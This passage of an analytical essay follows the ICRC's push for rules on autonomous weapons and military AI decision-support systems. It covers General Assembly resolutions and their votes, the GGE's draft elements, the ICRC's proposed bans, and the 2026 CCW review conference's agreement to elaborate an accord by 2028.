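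The ICRC had mentioned this kind of software to the First Committee by October 2021, but only to say that its proposed rules on autonomous weapons would still allow it. By 2025 it was making requests about the software, with Gisel asking states to keep people in control of any decision that endangers the "life, liberty, and dignity" of people caught up in a war. The corresponding sentence in the paper mentions life and dignity but not liberty. Adding liberty would cover, for example, software that helps an army decide whom to detain. Cordula Droege, the ICRC's chief legal officer, had already spoken on military AI in September, in the ICRC's *UN Security Council* statement.

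In its working paper, the ICRC says that IHL already regulates military uses of AI, and that states can reinforce it "where necessary" with further legal instruments, operational guidance or policy. The ICRC wants structured discussions in the General Assembly and elsewhere, but it has not called for a general treaty on military AI.

The paper grants that decision-support systems may help to avoid or reduce civilian harm if people design and use them properly. It then names three sources of risk:

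- It is difficult to predict what an AI system will produce, or to understand how and why it did so. An officer may not be able to tell why the software flagged a particular building.
- Good data are scarce in conflict zones.
- People tend to trust a machine's output too much, a habit known as automation bias.

The ICRC concludes that these systems must support human decisions and never "hinder or replace" them, and that armed forces must use them only within legal, policy and doctrinal frameworks that respect IHL. Otherwise the systems would reproduce unlawful or harmful results faster and on a larger scale. The paper gives no figures on how often such systems have prevented or caused civilian harm.

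Over-trust in software creates a problem for the ICRC's distinction. Suppose an officer approves every target the software suggests, a few seconds after it appears. Formally, a person has made each decision, so the weapon is not autonomous and the proposed treaty would not apply, even though the attacks would involve hardly any more human deliberation than if the weapon were autonomous. A government that disliked the treaty could use such an officer to avoid it. The ICRC's rule against replacing human decisions is aimed at this case, but it is only a recommendation, and the paper does not say how much thought an approval needs to count as a decision.

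The ICRC gave more detailed advice in 16 preliminary recommendations, which it sent to the Secretary-General for a report on military AI. The working paper groups them under eight main headings. Three cover the period before a system is used in combat: design requirements, testing and validation, and legal reviews (checks on whether its use would be lawful). Three cover its use: human control and judgement, operational constraints, and user training. The other two, after-action reviews and accountability, cover what follows. A defence ministry could adopt most of this advice without waiting for an international agreement.

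The Secretary-General's report, A/80/78, resulted from resolution 79/239, which the Netherlands and South Korea proposed and the Assembly adopted on 24 December 2024. The ICRC welcomed the resolution's support for using military AI only in compliance with existing law. The report, published in June 2025, set out opportunities and challenges, existing and emerging proposals for rules, and possible next steps.

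The same two countries proposed a follow-up in October 2025, with three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, the Dutch delegate described a gradual approach with no fixed endpoint. The Assembly adopted the proposal by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. Russia said the sponsors were promoting an exclusively Western idea of "responsible use" that is not in IHL. Iran, which abstained, thought it premature to claim that IHL fully applies to AI. Iran's objection is more damaging to the ICRC's position, because the ICRC relies on existing law here instead of asking for a treaty.

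On the same day, the Assembly "demanded" that states maintain human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes this as the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in those systems. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were among those that voted against it. The Assembly has never demanded anything comparable on autonomous weapons. The vote suggests that stronger wording can reduce support, though nuclear resolutions also divide states for other reasons.

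### Resolution 80/57

Austria and 20 other states tabled the third draft resolution on autonomous weapons, L.41, on 14 October, three days before Gisel's speech. It had four operative paragraphs, down from twelve in 2024. The most important was the third, in which the General Assembly called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the GGE's elements for an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations".

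Neither of the Assembly's earlier resolutions mentioned negotiations in its operative part. The phrase still falls well short of the ICRC's request, because "future" sets no date and "an instrument" need not be legally binding. But it does give the GGE's work a purpose, and some states objected to that.

Russia told the committee that the sponsors had quoted only the parts of the GGE's mandate that suited them and were trying to revise it. Russia had a point about the wording, since the sponsors left out the condition that the group must not prejudge the instrument's nature. But it is hard to see why states would spend three years drafting elements of an instrument if nobody meant to negotiate one.

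The United Kingdom, speaking for itself and 14 other states, including Australia, Canada, Finland, Japan, Poland, South Korea and Türkiye, interpreted the paragraph in a way that made it easier to accept. According to the United Nations transcript, the group welcomed the call to complete the GGE's work but said that any negotiations "must take place within the framework of the CCW" and should leave open what kind of instrument would result. The ICRC wanted states to use the Assembly as well, and to decide in advance that the outcome would be binding.

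The sponsors weakened other parts of the text. They did not propose another round of talks in New York and only encouraged states "to conduct further exchanges". In 2024 the Assembly had noted the Secretary-General's calls to conclude negotiations, but it now noted his calls to "commence" them and added his remark that the work in the CCW "is moving in the right direction". The sponsors also dropped the target of finishing the GGE's work by the end of 2025.

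The committee postponed its vote from 4 to 6 November. Before the vote, the secretariat announced corrections to two preambular paragraphs, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 26th plenary meeting* (2025). The corrections removed international criminal law from the bodies of law that the UN General Assembly document of 14 October had listed as applying to autonomous weapons. The committee then approved the draft by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The full General Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/57, by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions.

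| Assembly vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3: Belarus, North Korea, Russia | 15 |
| 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6: Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 7: Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |

The number of votes in favour barely changed, but the United States went from supporting the resolution to opposing it. Its delegate said the United States strongly supported the GGE and wanted it to reach a consensus outcome in 2026. The delegate objected to the paragraph on negotiations and the one welcoming the GGE's progress, because the language "does not reflect what has been agreed to in the CCW". The United States also called the May consultations unhelpful and did not want the Assembly to return to the subject in 2026, before anyone knew the outcome in Geneva.

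These reasons explain only part of the change. The United States had voted for the 2024 resolution, which created the consultations and put the subject on the next year's agenda. The 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons added a reference to negotiations, and there was a new administration in Washington. The United States also voted against the 2025 resolution on cluster munitions after years of abstaining, which suggests a harder line on arms control resolutions generally.

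India, which had voted against in 2023 and abstained in 2024, voted in favour in 2025. In its explanation of vote, it acknowledged the sponsors' efforts to accommodate its concerns. In 2024 it had complained about the references to human rights law and international criminal law, and about parallel processes. The sponsors dropped the reference to international criminal law and the New York talks. They kept the reference to human rights law, and India abstained only on the paragraph containing it.

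Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania, which had all joined the British statement, abstained in 2024 but not in 2025. The disappearance of the New York talks probably made the text easier for them to support, as it did for India. Poland and Türkiye had also joined the statement but still abstained. Israel, which had abstained on both earlier resolutions, voted against.

Paragraphs put to separate votes again received less support than the full text, according to Reaching Critical Will. In the Assembly, 138 states voted for the paragraph on future negotiations, with 5 against and 14 abstaining. The paragraph noting the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty passed by 140 to 3, with 14 abstentions. No state asked for a separate vote on the paragraph that stresses the role of humans in the use of force but does not specify how large that role should be.

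Stop Killer Robots called the text "a modest approach". It said it was "extremely disappointing" that the resolution did not reflect what it saw as most states' desire to start treaty negotiations urgently, and it regretted the loss of further consultations. The criticism describes the text fairly. The claim about most states is harder to check, because the Assembly has never voted on whether to open negotiations, and a state could vote for resolution 80/57 while holding the British reading.

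The sponsors could have lost dozens of votes and still passed a stronger resolution, perhaps even one that opened negotiations in New York. But doing so would have risked the goodwill of states such as India and the British group, whose consent they needed in Geneva, where the GGE had two sessions left before the CCW's review conference in November 2026. Their concessions won India's vote but did not keep that of the United States, which could block a treaty in Geneva by itself.

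## 2026: the renewed appeal, the fourth resolution and the missed deadline

In June 2026 the ICRC published a short advocacy paper, *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, on what states should do in the rest of the year. The ICRC asked them to strengthen the rolling text, reaffirm the urgency of starting negotiations (including through a First Committee resolution), and use the CCW's review conference in November to launch negotiations on a new protocol.

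In October 2025 the ICRC had asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026 through any available channel. It now asked them only to launch negotiations in 2026, and to do so in the CCW. The ICRC was still asking for binding law, since a CCW protocol binds the states that join it, but Russia or the United States could block one on its own. The ICRC probably chose the CCW because the GGE was about to finish its work and the review conference meets only once every five years.

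Some of the ICRC's arguments were new. It told governments that clear rules would spare weapons developers costly redesigns and legal risk, and would give countries shared standards. It also disputed the claim that new weapons are more precise and humane, saying that the most technologically sophisticated recent wars had brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" instead of better outcomes for civilians. This is a fair reply to the view that technology protects civilians by itself, but it is weaker evidence about autonomy, since people presumably chose most of the targets in those wars.

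The ICRC cited the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which states agreed to before the weapons were widely used, as a precedent. The comparison does not fit all autonomous weapons, since armies already rely on some, such as missile defences. It fits the proposed ban on targeting people better, because the use of autonomous weapons for that purpose was still unconfirmed in 2026.

### The renewed joint call

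On 25 August, six days before the GGE's last session, Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their 2023 appeal. They said the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" by letting machines target people autonomously, and that negotiations "must begin now", according to a Reuters report in The Irish Times. In a passage quoted by Common Dreams, they said weapon technology had advanced "at record speed" and the law was falling further behind. They called the November conference "the clearest path available" to a decision to negotiate. Like the June paper, the appeal now called for talks to start. With four months of the year left, finishing a treaty was no longer realistic.

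Experts cited in an AFP report in Al-Monitor (2026) said there was no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target humans directly. In the same report, Laurent Gisel said that autonomous weapons "are already used in the battlefield" and in a wider range of environments, which raises the risk to civilians. The two statements are compatible because the ICRC's definition also covers weapons aimed at objects. By November, activists were saying that some forces had already deployed armed drones able to strike targets independently. It is hard for outside observers to tell whether such a drone has ever used that ability, because a drone that picks its own target can look the same as one whose operator picks the target.

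The Irish Times also reported that Russia and the United States, among others, opposed new binding instruments because they considered existing law sufficient. Russia had said so for years. For the United States, this is blunter than its 2023 position that states should clarify how the law applies before negotiating anything, although Reuters may have simplified a more qualified view.

### What the GGE's draft lacked

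The GGE's July draft report contained a set of elements for a possible instrument. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called these elements "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations and urged states not to dilute them. It also named two serious omissions.

| Subject | July draft | ICRC's request |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | Bans use where nobody can anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as IHL requires; also requires predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Keep |
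| Human control | Requires human judgement and control, with specific practical measures | Keep in full detail |
| Testing | Requires testing and evaluation, including in realistic and variable environments | Keep |
| Weapons that target people | No ban | Add a ban |
| Types of target | No restriction to objects that are military by nature | Restore the restriction from earlier drafts |

The draft therefore went a long way towards the ICRC's first proposed ban but did not address the second, which would go further beyond existing law.

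To fill that gap, the ICRC proposed a paragraph prohibiting states from developing or using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The first part of this wording closely follows the landmine treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. This gives it a precedent in treaty law, but it may also have made the proposal harder to accept for the European governments that had just left that treaty because of Russia.

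The wording helps clarify how to treat attacks on crewed tanks, which the ICRC's 2021 position left open. A weapon whose target profile describes a tank does not search for people, even though it will probably kill some. The ICRC lists tanks and warships among the objects that autonomous weapons could still attack, so it evidently did not mean the ban to cover attacks on them. This makes the rule easier for armed forces to accept, but the ban would not protect everyone an autonomous weapon might kill without a person having chosen the target.

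The ICRC gave three reasons for the ban:

- It still found it "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations. Besides the familiar cases of wounded and surrendering fighters, it cited the rule against giving "no quarter", which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.
- If states developed the weapons for war, police and security forces might use them too. Human rights law lets officials use force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary, which a weapon that fires on detecting a person could hardly assess.
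- Armed groups, criminals and terrorists might acquire or modify the weapons, as they have done with others.

The ethical argument about dignity and moral agency, central in 2021, hardly appears here. The ICRC mentions ethical concerns in general terms, then argues from law and likely misuse. This was sensible at the GGE, where Russia had already said that ethical principles alone could not justify a ban. The second and third reasons support prohibiting development as well as use, because an army's promise to use such weapons carefully does not bind whoever acquires them later.

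The second omission concerns the kinds of object a weapon may attack. Under IHL, an object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A warship qualifies by nature. A bridge may qualify by location, and a civilian building may qualify by purpose if an army intends to move into it. A civilian bus qualifies by use while it carries soldiers, and stops qualifying when it returns to civilian use.

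The ICRC gave the same reason for the restriction as in 2021. A target such as the bus may change status between launch and strike, but a military radar almost certainly will not. The restriction would lower the risk but not remove it, because a tank remains military by nature even while its crew is climbing out to surrender.

Versions of the rolling text from May and December 2025 had contained this restriction, so it was removed from the GGE's draft in the first half of 2026. The ICRC does not say who wanted it removed or why. One likely objection is that it would stop an army from sending an autonomous weapon to look for civilian lorries carrying ammunition, or for houses that enemy soldiers had occupied. The army could still attack these targets, but a person would have to choose each one.

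The ICRC took some risk in asking a body that works by consensus to both protect a text and reopen it, since states could respond by proposing deletions. It reduced the risk by describing its additions as elements that any future binding instrument would need, so states could adopt the draft without them and still negotiate over them later. The ICRC then asked for a mandate to negotiate in 2027, in effect accepting that the 2026 deadline would pass.

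### The text of September and the committee's autumn session

The GGE's final session ran from 31 August to 4 September, according to the ICRC (2026). The next day the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that 128 countries had agreed on a text, according to an AFP report in Arab News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). AFP described the text as defining lethal autonomous weapons and as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The text was not yet public when Berendsen announced the agreement.

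The figure of 128 is the number of parties to the CCW. None of them, including Russia and the United States, blocked the text, but this does not show that all 128 wanted to turn it into law. The parties left the decision on negotiations to November, and campaign groups were already criticising leading countries for delaying. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had urged states to strengthen the draft, to support it as a basis for negotiations, and to declare in the First Committee that they intended to start negotiating urgently.

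The ICRC published its working paper for the committee on 1 October (ICRC, 2026). Gisel again spoke for the organisation in its *Statement to the UN General Assembly's First Committee* (2026), published on 14 October. On 19 October, Véronique Christory spoke in the thematic discussion on nuclear weapons, and the ICRC published an abridged text as *Statement on nuclear weapons to the UN General Assembly's First Committee* (2026).

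The committee's fourth resolution on autonomous weapons received 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That was seven more than in 2025 and one fewer than the record set in 2023. Support in the committee has stayed within a narrow range since the first vote, even though the requests in the 2023 to 2025 resolutions differed considerably.

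### The review conference

The ICRC intervened twice more in the days before the conference. Spoljaric issued a statement, *States must act to ensure the future of warfare* (ICRC, 2026), on 12 November, and the ICRC (2026) published its recommendations for the conference the next day.

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November. In a video message, Guterres urged delegates to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had already proposed that the conference launch negotiations. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report in Newsday, says they wanted rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability.

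About 100 countries supported legally binding rules within a short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to the Reuters report *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* in The Jerusalem Post. Reuters does not explain how it arrived at the number, and the countries may have wanted different rules. Even so, 100 would be more than three quarters of the CCW's parties, whereas only 42 states told the GGE in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. The ICRC's claim of broad support for new law had little evidence behind it in 2024, but it looks much better founded after this conference.

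Because the CCW decides by consensus, the majority could not outvote the others. The talks ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as Newsday reported, but did not commit to binding rules.

The verb "elaborate" is ambiguous. The General Assembly has used it for treaty negotiations, as in 2019, when it set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime. States that want a treaty can therefore argue that the CCW's parties have agreed to draft an accord, a step beyond the GGE's earlier task of working out elements for one. Opponents can reply that an accord may be a political declaration. The parties had postponed the dispute over legal form in 2023 and had still not resolved it.

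The three opponents had also voted against the Assembly's 2025 resolution. Both news agencies say Russia did the most to weaken the outcome. Newsday attributes that view to advocacy groups, who said that Russia, like the United States, wanted more freedom to develop the weapons. According to The Jerusalem Post, an unnamed diplomat told Reuters that the military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol, but that one was still possible and the new mandate was at least short. None of the three opponents blocked the extension, though any of them could have.

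States missed the deadline in the original joint call by a wide margin. In 2023, Guterres and Spoljaric had asked states to conclude negotiations by 2026. The Associated Press described this as a deadline for launching negotiations, which states also missed. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, called the result a "significant achievement", but conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty and that Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026.

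Campaigners were more critical. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, said states were putting the problem off for two more years. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, said they had settled for talk "while these weapons enable atrocities". Newsday quoted Frederico Meyer, the ambassador of Brazil, one of the seven sponsors, as explaining that "Diplomats are very slow." That is true, but it understates the opponents' responsibility, since about 100 countries were apparently ready to go faster.

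The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a legally binding instrument, and again called for binding rules. On 24 November, Spoljaric addressed the UN Security Council in a debate on resolving conflicts amid rapid technological change. The ICRC published her speech as *No weapon, technology or method of war* (2026), whose full title adds that none of these should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.
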